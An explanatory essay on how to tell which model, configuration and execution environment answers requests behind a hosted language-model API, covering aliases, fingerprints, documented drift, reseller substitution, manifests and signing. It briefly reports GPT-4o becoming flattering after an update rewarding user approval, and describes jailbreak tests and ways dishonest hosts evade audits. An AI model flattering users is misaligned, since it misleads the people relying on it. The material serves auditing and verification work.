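# Identifying the machine-learning model behind an interface: versions, execution environments and attestation

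## What a model interface is and what it would mean to identify it

Most people who use a large language model never have a copy of it. The model runs on a provider's computers, and users reach it through a model interface, usually a web API, which is an address where a program sends requests and receives replies. A request contains some text and a name, such as "claude-fable-5" or "gpt-4o", and the reply contains more text. Identifying the model behind the interface means establishing what produced the reply, firmly enough for a relying party to act on the answer. The relying party may be a researcher who repeats an experiment, a company that tested a model before building on it, an auditor, a court or another program.

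Ordinary software seldom raises the question, because its identifiers are stable. A public notice of a security flaw lists the affected versions, and an audit of a device's firmware cites the file's hash, a short string computed from the file's data that changes if even one bit of the data changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that security researchers have mostly been able to take the link between a name and what it refers to for granted. They cannot do this with a hosted model, because the provider assembles the service at the time of each request from parts that are updated on separate schedules, and the public name often stays the same when the parts change.

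### One request, layer by layer

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for developers who use the company's Claude models, shows that the model that answers a request can differ from the one requested. A sample request names "claude-fable-5", includes a short message, allows fallback to a second model, and limits the reply to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). The reply contains the generated text, a reason for stopping, token counts and a "model" field. In one sample reply, that field contains "claude-opus-4-8" because a safety filter blocked the request to Fable 5 and the API ran the same request on Opus 4.8. The reply marks this switch. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the conversation can go straight to Opus 4.8 without that marker, so a program has to check the "model" field and the usage record to detect the switch.

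The first layer is routing, the choice of a model and of a group of machines to run it. Routing can also go wrong by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August 2025 a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user sent to one of these servers tended to stay there, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none.

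Next, the provider or an application's developer adds text. A system prompt puts standing instructions before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. A retrieval step may look up documents and insert passages from them. These additions don't change the model, but they can measurably change its results. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company's API was not affected, so for four days Opus 4.7 could perform differently on coding tasks in Claude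 Code than through the API.

Filters before and after the model block or reroute requests and answers that look dangerous, and they can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 presents the two as configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is available to a small number of vetted partners, with the relevant filters lifted. Where its filters trigger, Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8. A caller who learned the exact weights behind an interface would still not know which of these two products was answering.

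The assembled text then reaches the part that people usually mean by "the model". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the weights, billions of numbers set by training, turn those tokens into a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithm of that probability, the log-probability, with each token of the reply, which is about the closest an outsider can get to seeing the computation. Providers may also quantise the weights, which means storing them or calculating with them at lower numerical precision. This saves memory and money but shifts the probabilities slightly. Decoding settings then govern how the software picks the next token. Temperature controls how far it strays from the most likely token, and a top-p limit excludes the least likely ones. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, so one different pick early on can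 change the rest of the answer.

All of this runs on particular software and chips. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on each, which is a looser standard than the same output. On the TPUs, two parts of the calculation used different precision and sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, so the most probable token could be dropped. Engineers fixed that in August 2025, which exposed a second fault in a shortcut for finding the top candidates. The shortcut gave wrong results only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5, whose name and weights had not changed.

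The configuration is everything on this path that can alter the output. The execution environment is the part that runs the weights, from the serving software and numerical routines to the accelerators and any surrounding harness. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note that governance frameworks concentrate on changes to the model, while many changes after release are made to the prompts, filters, retrieval and routing around it.

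### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the problem using a set *I* of identifiers and a set *S* of configurations, distinguished as finely as some class of claims requires. A resolution is a map *r* from *I* to *S* ∪ {⊥}, where ⊥ means that the identifier resolves to no configuration. A context *C* is a time window, a jurisdiction, a population of users or some combination. The resolution is stable for an identifier *i* over *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every observation *c* in *C*. Referential stability therefore always depends on the context, so a name can be stable for an afternoon but not over a year, or in Germany but not across Europe.

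A claim about the system called *i*, for use in *C*, is bound if *r* is stable for *i* over *C* and *r*(*i*) is not ⊥. The second condition is necessary because a name that never resolves to anything is also stable. A claim that fails either condition is unbound, though it can still be true. "This model refuses to explain how to make nerve agents" asserts both that somebody tested a configuration and it refused, and that whoever uses the name in *C* will reach that configuration. If the second assertion is false, today's user may learn nothing from even an excellent test. A researcher who tries to replicate the test and gets a different result also cannot tell whether the claim was false, the methods differed or the system changed.

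Git, the version-control system, has names of both sorts. It computes the hash of a commit, a saved state of a project, from the commit's content, so different content has a different hash and nobody can redirect the old one. A branch name such as "main" is meant to move and follows the newest commit. Tags fall in between. Programmers attach them to releases and by convention leave them alone, though Git lets them move or delete one. Many names for hosted models work like branches. Dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" are closer to tags than to commit hashes. The "system_fingerprint" field, OpenAI's own label for the system behind that name, took many values when Ristea and Mavroudis polled it.

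The definitions leave two questions open. The first is how finely to specify *S*. Resolution fails when a name leads to "materially different" configurations, but the definitions don't settle which differences are material. If the type of chip counts, most large services are always unstable, but if it doesn't, the definitions miss the TPU fault. Each buyer has to decide what counts, and one who cares about refusal rates will reasonably decide differently from one who needs identical output.

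An interface could also meet the formal condition for stability for years without any outsider being able to tell, because the condition concerns what happens on the provider's machines. Abraham and Bucknall sampled nine providers and found none with a public means of checking that the system behind a name matches the one in the provider's safety evaluation. The "model" field in a reply is the provider's assertion, and some researchers already treat it with due caution. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that every successful call to two DeepSeek names, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", returned the same served identifier, "deepseek-v4-flash", and the same fingerprint. The paper treats the two names as two settings of one build, but adds that the match does not independently verify identical weights.

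### Drift, substitution and concealed change

How much proof a relying party needs depends on who might have changed the configuration, and why.

Ordinary drift is the most common case and involves no deceit. Providers fix bugs, tighten filters, test new versions on a fraction of users and follow different rules in different countries, all under one model name. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout. Providers may also not know that a model's behaviour has changed. When complaints about Claude reached Anthropic in early August 2025, its staff could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints. A rule requiring providers to announce changes would not have helped users in those weeks, but repeated outside measurement might have. Such measurement has a fair chance of detecting drift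 because nobody is trying to fool it.

Substitution occurs when a host or reseller advertises one model and runs another, or an altered copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host needs far less hardware if it bills for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but serves the 70-billion version, or a quantised copy. A host may also divert requests to a less busy model under load. They frame the audit as a statistical test that compares *P*<sub>spec</sub>(*y*|*x*), the probability that the advertised model gives output *y* to prompt *x*, with *P*<sub>actual</sub>(*y*|*x*), the same probability for the interface. If the host is honest, the two agree on all the prompts that users send. Open weights give the auditor an advantage, because anyone with enough hardware can run the advertised model and compare.

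A dishonest host can make this test harder by sending a share *p* of requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. The auditor then sees the mixture *p*·*P*<sub>spec</sub> + (1−*p*)·*P*<sub>alt</sub>, where *P*<sub>alt</sub> belongs to the cheaper model. At *p* = 0.9, the test needs many more samples. The host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those, or stop returning log-probabilities. Hosts can also differ openly and without any intent to defraud. Microsoft's Azure, as Abraham and Bucknall document, applies content filters by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without them, so the buyer gets a different system under the same name.

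The hardest case is a provider who changes the configuration and tunes the new one to give the old answers on the tests an auditor is likely to run. The provider can learn what those tests are from public benchmarks and its own request logs. If the weights are secret, the auditor has no reference copy, and Ristea and Mavroudis argue that even unlimited queries do not help against someone who has optimised against the auditor's method. Private test questions, rotated over time, can catch a provider who tuned only to the public ones. Detecting tuning that those questions miss requires evidence from the machine or the computation, which the provider has to help produce.

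A hidden change can affect very few requests, as an episode from June 2026 suggests. In the first version of the Fable 5 system card, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted at length on his weblog, Anthropic announced safeguards against requests aimed at building frontier language models. The safeguards would be invisible to users and would work by altering the prompt, by steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal state as it runs) or by a small trained add-on to the weights. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company switched to a visible fallback to an Opus model, a revision recorded in the card's changelog for 11 June. Anthropic had published the policy, so this was not concealment in Ristea and Mavroudis's sense, and nothing indicates that anyone tuned it to pass audits. But a caller could not have known which answers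 were affected. At the estimated rate, an auditor drawing requests at random from all traffic would have needed more than 3,000, on average, to find an affected one.

### What evidence has to establish

For any of these interfaces, a relying party wants to know which weights ran, in what environment they ran, and whether a given output came from them. Establishing one of these facts may not establish the others, and the usual tools establish them separately.

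A provider can publish a hash of the weights file. If even a hash would reveal too much, it can publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the data without revealing it, so that nobody can swap the data later unnoticed. A digital signature ties a document to its signer, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed exactly this document. A signed manifest, which lists the parts of a configuration with a hash or commitment for each, shows what the provider declares but not what its machines then loaded.

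Evidence about the environment can come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what software the TEE has loaded, and a remote party checks it. But a provider could keep a genuine, attested copy running and answer customers from another machine. To rule this out, each reply must be linked to the run that produced it. One way is to keep a signing key inside the TEE and sign every reply with it. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the provider convince anyone that an output follows from committed weights and a stated input without disclosing the weights. Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still carry a substantial overhead for large models.

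Even if a provider supplies all of this evidence and every check passes, the relying party knows where the text came from, but the answer may still be bad. Identifying software doesn't make it safe. A security advisory identifies the exact version that is vulnerable, but doesn't fix it. If Anthropic had attested its TPU servers in late August 2025, the attestation would have been valid even though the build they were running sometimes dropped the most probable token.

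Knowing where an answer came from also does not make it repeatable. At any temperature above zero, the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. At zero it should always pick the most likely token, but the computed probabilities can change with whatever else the server is processing. A fixed random seed helps only while the same version stays in service, and Abraham and Bucknall observe that neither a seed nor a temperature of zero prevents the version from changing. During the TPU fault, Anthropic's engineers found that the same prompt could work perfectly on one request and fail on the next.

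## What provider names and version strings pin down in practice

The name in a request is usually either an alias or a snapshot. An alias is a pointer that the provider can move to a newer model. A snapshot is a saved version that the provider promises not to replace, and its name often contains a release date. The usual advice to developers is to experiment with aliases and use snapshots for anything that has to stay the same. This is sound advice, but how much a snapshot keeps the same depends on which parts of the configuration the provider has promised not to change.

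### Aliases and snapshots

OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias whose underlying model changes often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced it on 28 May 2026 and pointed it at a newer model on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Its definition also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying users in October. OpenAI recommends other names for production. It also calls chat-latest a "snapshot", so that word alone doesn't guarantee a fixed model.

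Real snapshots come with a stronger promise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for its flagship model, says they let customers lock in one version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". In early September 2026, the list under that sentence contained only one name, "gpt-6-astra", with no date. The list includes both snapshots and aliases, and OpenAI did not say which this was. A customer who built on it had to trust that OpenAI would not point the name at a different model, as it does with chat-latest.

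Anthropic is clearer, although its naming rule changed partway through a product line. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every name from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards identifies a fixed snapshot even though it has no date, and an updated version gets a new name. For some older models, the undated name is an alias that can switch to a newer snapshot. A reader can't tell from the strings that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* advised using dated names in production, because aliases typically switched within a week of a new release. Anyone who learnt the rule then would take "claude-sonnet-4-6" for an alias, which Anthropic now lists as a common misconception.

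Anthropic also promises not to update "the weights or configuration" behind an existing name. "Configuration" must be meant narrowly, because a few lines later Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change over time. It advises customers who see a steady model start to behave oddly to suspect an infrastructure update first. The name therefore fixes the weights, but much of the rest of the service can change. If a new filter starts refusing chemistry questions, last week's refusal test no longer describes the service, even though the name is still correct.

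OpenAI's promise sounds broader because it covers performance and behaviour, but OpenAI has also changed what a model can do without changing its dated name. On 20 August 2026 it added support for transparent backgrounds to the image model "gpt-image-2-2026-04-21". Hardly any customer will have minded, but the change made a list of that snapshot's limitations out of date.

### Retirement

A snapshot also stops working eventually. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants and image models. Notice for previews can be as short as two weeks. OpenAI makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns. Programs can read the shutdown date from an optional field in the API's list of models.

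Notice can be shorter than these minimums suggest. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down its remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their "mini" versions, on 14 January 2027. The policy doesn't appear to class these models as specialised or preview. The exception for safety or compliance may apply, but OpenAI gives no reason next to the dates, so a customer who had planned around six months could not tell whether it does.

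A snapshot can last more than two years or less than one, counting from the date in its name. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for the first GPT-4o snapshot, "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", which gives it about 29 months. The image model from April 2026 is due to shut down in February 2027, after less than ten months. Other researchers can repeat an experiment on a snapshot only until it shuts down, although OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards.

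A shutdown is easier to notice than a moved alias, because the caller gets an error instead of a plausible answer from a different model. However, shutdown notices can be unclear about which names they cover. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, a customer who used "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" in production asked whether the undated "gpt-5-mini" would survive that model's shutdown. OpenAI's current list has both names in the same row, so the shutdown covers both. The row for GPT-4o has the family's name and two dated names, but the string "gpt-4o" does not appear as a separate entry.

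### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Dated names are still coarse labels, and a few providers attach a more specific one to each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis consider OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" the most detailed of these. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the older of its two main text APIs, defines it as a representation of the backend configuration the model runs with. Developers can use it with a random seed to detect backend changes that might affect whether outputs repeat. OpenAI doesn't document what the backend configuration includes.

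To find out how the field behaves, Ristea and Mavroudis polled six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent each name about two batches of 100 requests a day, all with the same prompt, the same seed and a temperature of zero. Every request came from one account in the United States, with one access token and a stable network address. They collected 11,600 replies per name, or 69,600 in total. Because the client setup never changed, they attribute any variation in the fingerprint to OpenAI's side.

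| Model name, steadiest first | Share of replies with the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

At these rates, a researcher who followed OpenAI's advice and watched the field for changes would see them almost constantly, so the field is useless as a change alarm. Two replies drawn at random from the whole period would share a fingerprint at most 18.8% of the time for the steadiest name and at most 7.2% of the time for "gpt-4.1".

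The values do vary with the snapshot, however. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 fingerprints with "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", 94% of those seen for that snapshot. According to OpenAI's documentation, the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time. "gpt-4.1" and its dated snapshot shared 156 fingerprints. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared none with any other name in the survey. So the field seems to distinguish snapshots quite reliably, and to divide each one into dozens of states that nobody outside OpenAI can interpret. For "gpt-4.1", 67 fingerprints never appeared under its snapshot, while only 7 of the snapshot's never appeared under the alias. Ristea and Mavroudis don't discuss this difference. The alias may reach machines that the dated name doesn't, or the rare values may just not have come up.

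Ristea and Mavroudis report 137 fingerprints for GPT-4o but no comparison of the replies, so their data don't show that the model behaved in 137 different ways. A new fingerprint could reflect new weights, a different data centre, or a minor software release with no effect on any answer. Their definition of instability requires configurations that differ materially, which an undocumented label can't show. The study does establish its narrower conclusion that nobody can use the field as a stable reference, even with a dated model name. It gives much less support to their remark that this much variation is enough to defeat methods that recognise a model from the distribution of its outputs, because testing that would require comparing outputs.

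OpenAI now marks both the fingerprint field and the seed as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis found no fingerprint in the newer Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for new projects. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through that API. It also accepts no custom temperature and returns no log-probabilities, so a developer building an agent on it has fewer ways to detect a change than a GPT-4o user had in 2024.

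vLLM is open-source software that many hosts use to serve models, and its *fingerprint* documentation describes what its version of the string contains. By default, the string gives the software's version, how the server splits work across chips, and eight characters of a hash of settings that include the model's identity and quantisation. When the string changes, an outsider has some idea why. But the operator can replace it with any text or leave it out, so the documentation helps outsiders interpret an honest host's string without protecting them against a dishonest host.

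### Drift on the record

The dispute over whether hosted models change while people are using them began in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Newspapers and users misread these results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

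The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor soon pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so March scored higher even though neither version was working out the answer. In the revised paper, which added composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The programming result had a similar explanation, because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test tried to run the marks as well. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people had misread a change in behaviour as a loss of capability.

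Whether GPT-4 had become less able matters less for identification than it did for the headlines, because a program that fed its code straight into a compiler broke in June either way. The comparison was also possible only because OpenAI kept both dated versions running at the same time. OpenAI scheduled one for shutdown in March 2026 and the other for October, so nobody can now expect to repeat the comparison.

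The companies' own accounts are better evidence of drift than outside tests, because the people who made the change say what it was. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, so the weights changed while the name stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the episode invalidated earlier evaluations of the model. That is true of evaluations done in ChatGPT, where people chose "GPT-4o" from a menu and could not select a dated version. But they offer no evidence that the update reached the dated snapshots in the API, which a careful researcher would have used.

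The bugs in Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem affected people who used dated model names. Besides the misrouting and the fault that dropped the most likely token, a bad setting on some TPU servers from 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters back. None of the three bugs changed the weights, so none would break the promise Anthropic now makes about its model names.

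They also show how much the service can differ between two sellers of the same snapshot. The misrouting peaked at 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests but never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, in a version from October 2025, still stated that models with the same snapshot date were identical across all platforms and did not change. This was presumably correct about the weights, but a developer comparing the two services in late August would have had reason to doubt it.

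Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes. One was the system prompt that shortened answers in April. Another was a March decision to cut waiting times by lowering the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. Anthropic reversed that decision in April after users objected. The third was a bug. Engineers meant the software to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept doing so at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. For weeks, the model behaved noticeably differently inside Claude Code than it did for people who called it by name through the API, who got what Anthropic had promised.

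A more recent case came to light without complaints. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in how both models encoded images, kept the same two names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. This is about as good as disclosure gets at present, because a dated public entry listed the affected models and told customers what to do. But the version before the fix had no name of its own, so a published image score for "gpt-6-sol" from those first three days applies to a system that customers can no longer call.

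Regulators run into the same difficulty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the problem. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which xAI deployed as the remedy. To check the remedy, an authority would need to tell the two versions apart, and it can't do that from the name "Grok" alone.

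### Resellers

In all these cases, the company named on the model was at least the one that answered the request. Many people buy access from someone else, because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do not sell where they live or because the official price is too high. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services they call shadow APIs, which sell access to proprietary models through the reseller's own accounts, get around regional restrictions, and do not disclose where they send requests. Their definition excludes open channels such as Microsoft's Azure.

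To find such services, the researchers started from papers accepted at two research conferences in 2024. Among 2,113 papers with public code, they identified 92 projects that called a language-model API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow endpoint. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses, found repositories containing further addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers that had relied on them, including 116 papers accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Because the search started from research code, it would miss any services that academics don't use, so the 17 may not cover the whole market.

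Zhang and colleagues closely tested three of the services, chosen for their popularity, public access and range of models. They tested eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Between September and December 2025 they sent identical prompts to the endpoints and to the official APIs. They ran mathematics and science benchmarks on all eight models, but used only three, one from each model family, for the tests in medicine and law and for harmful requests disguised by four known jailbreak methods. They also recorded response times and token counts, and ran two statistical tests of the model's identity.

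The first test compares an endpoint's answers with those of a library of known models and picks the closest. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest was not the advertised model. For three more, it was the right model but an unusually poor match. On six test endpoints that Zhang and colleagues built with known models, this test wrongly flagged an endpoint serving its advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 such endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so chance is unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. The second test checks whether two sets of outputs plausibly come from the same source. By a count of the published results, it rejected a common source in 40 of 66 comparisons between a shadow endpoint and the official one.

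It is less certain which models actually ran behind those eleven. One service's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which is the kind of cheaper substitute a buyer would fear. Other mismatches make no sense as a way to save money. One endpoint advertised as GPT-4o mini looked like the larger GPT-4o, another advertised as GPT-5 mini looked like GPT-5, and two advertised as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Careless routing, or a test that confuses closely related models, would explain these at least as well as fraud. The trial on known endpoints included both Gemini models but no pairing of a "mini" model with its larger version.

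At two services, the endpoints advertised as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, yet their accuracy on a competition mathematics test was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on that test when Zhang and colleagues ran it alone. They suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the advertised model on standard tasks, but it seems much likelier that a different model answered the mathematics questions. Perhaps the services sent different requests to different models, or perhaps the model they used was missing from the library and GLM-4-9B was the nearest entry. The matching test can therefore reveal a discrepancy without identifying the model being served.

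An endpoint can also pass the identity check and still be a poor substitute. All three services returned answers that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam where the official API scored 83.82%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or reduced. That doesn't fit well with their second test, which found no difference between these endpoints and the official one on competition mathematics, where missing reasoning should lower scores most. The three services are run by different people but scored within a point of each other on the medical exam, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier, shared relay software or something in the way the test queried all three.

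Across the 24 endpoints, price had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy, so on this evidence buyers can't use it as a guide either. Zhang and colleagues write that this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful, but a regression on 24 data points that explains 15% of the variation is too weak to refute it.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about deception near the beginning of their paper than they are later. They first say that a match with some other model supports substitution but doesn't prove it, and they use "deceptive model claim" to mean a mismatch between the label and the evidence, whatever the operator intended. Later they write that substitution is widespread among the endpoints they tested, and they refer to the costs of "shadow API deception". The evidence supports the earlier, more cautious wording, because they did not contact the resellers,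 for fear that the endpoints would change or vanish during the study, and a reseller who buys from another reseller may have been cheated too.

For research that used these services, the size of the error matters more than the operator's motives. Under one jailbreak method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness (higher is more harmful), compared with about 0.67 through the three resellers. A safety paper that used any of the three would have unknowingly reported Gemini 2.5 Flash as safer than it was. Four of the 17 services have since closed, so nobody can now test which models they served.

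## Building an identifier from weights, configuration and signatures

A researcher who runs an open model can identify it by its content. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a study of language-model errors, lists seven open Qwen and Llama models with their commit hashes on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Each hash identifies the exact weights. The researchers also used DeepSeek's hosted API, where they could identify the model only by name. After DeepSeek released V4.1 on 10 September 2026, requests to the old name "deepseek-v4-flash" went to the new version.

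A provider could also identify a hosted model by its content. It would hash each part of the configuration, combine the hashes into one, sign the result and record it in a public log. Free software already does this for models that people download, but the identifier for a model that stays on the provider's machines has to cover more parts, some of them secret.

### From many files to one hash

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) names two properties that the function needs: collision resistance, which makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, and preimage resistance, which makes it infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash. Collision resistance protects customers against the provider, which could otherwise prepare two models with the same hash and swap them after an audit.

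Large models come in many files. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into chunks of around 20 GB and accepts no file above 50 GB. The weights come with a tokenizer, configuration files and sometimes code, and these smaller files need protection too. The format of the weight files is also a security concern. Google (2025) warns that an attacker can plant code in a saved model as well as alter its weights.

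Hashing the whole package as a single block would mean rehashing hundreds of gigabytes after a one-line edit to a configuration file. Signing each file separately would let anybody combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another without invalidating any signature.

A manifest avoids both problems. The signer computes a hash *h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*f*<sub>i</sub>) for each file *f*<sub>i</sub>, lists each hash beside its file path, and writes the list in a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that the same entries always produce the same bytes. Hashing that list gives one root hash for the model. Changing any file changes its entry and therefore the root hash.

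A Merkle tree is another way to get a root. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. For four files, with ‖ for joining two strings:

*R* = *H*( *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>) ‖ *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>4</sub>) )

To prove that the third file belongs to *R*, the provider supplies the file, *h*<sub>4</sub> and *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>), and the verifier computes the rest. A proof for *n* files needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes, or about ten for a thousand files. A plain list works well for a few dozen files. A tree is better for very many files, or when the provider wants to reveal one entry and keep the others private.

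Hashing the weights once per release takes little time. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and filled 8.6 GB in their tests. At that rate a terabyte would take about 50 minutes, though hashing several files at once shortens this. Speed matters more to someone who wants to check the weights every time a server loads them. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes on the GPU, and its fastest method was usually 11 to 269 times faster than the processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3. For SHA-256, which modern processors accelerate in hardware, it was at most about 30 times faster on the same GPU.

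### Who vouched for these bytes

Anyone can compute a root hash, so it doesn't show who released the model. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on the public model sites showed whether an upload matched what its makers had trained. Their project, part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), uses a signature format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

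An OMS signature is a small file with three layers. The innermost layer is a statement that lists the model's files and their hashes. An envelope around it holds the statement and the signature. The outer layer, called a "bundle", adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature file sits beside the model, so signing does not change the model's own files.

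The signer can use a long-lived secret key, but whoever steals that key can sign anything. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the signer instead logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the login to a signing key for just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into Rekor, a public log built as an append-only Merkle tree, and the signer receives a proof that the entry is there. Users can still check the signature after the certificate has expired.

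An insider with access to a company's signing identity can sign a model, and Sigstore's log only makes the signature visible to people who check the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it claims that, because of the log, a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company". The project's instructions, in a copy from 2024, recommend that Sigstore users watch the log for unexpected entries under their names.

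For a hosted model, a log would also help catch a provider who signs one manifest for the auditor and another for customers. Both signatures would be valid. If customers accept only manifests that appear in the log, the auditor can find the customers' manifest there, provided everyone sees the same entries.

To verify a signature, a user has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM signs some of its Granite models, and its *signature verification* instructions name the IBM address that must appear in the certificate. A user who accepted any valid signature would also accept an altered model that an attacker had signed under another name. The check also covers files other than the weights. In Red Hat's worked example, verification fails after the configuration file is deleted from a signed copy of Granite, even though the weights are unchanged.

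*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the claim behind such a signature as "model X has been generated with this digest, as attested by identity A". The customer learns who vouched for which bytes, but not which bytes a server is running. Old signatures also stay valid, so a host can present last year's release as the latest unless the customer knows which root is current.

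The signature also can't reveal tampering before the signing. An insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI advises producers to sign it at both points. CoSAI also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". This is less convincing, because if a signed model turns out to be faulty, the signature is good evidence that the producer released it that way.

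### A manifest for a hosted model

OMS began with files that a user can download and hash. But its statements can carry extra fields, which a provider could use to describe a service. The manifest below is for an invented service, and each entry is a public hash, plain text or a commitment.

| Field | What the entry covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All weights at the precision served, and the hashing method | Public hash |
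| Tokenizer | Vocabulary and splitting rules | Public hash |
| Chat template | Markers that separate instructions, user text and replies | Public hash, or a commitment if the template is secret |
| System prompt | The provider's standing instructions | Commitment, unless the provider publishes the text |
| Filters | Classifier weights, thresholds, and what happens after a block | Public hash for the weights, commitment for thresholds and rules |
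| Decoding defaults | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | Plain text |
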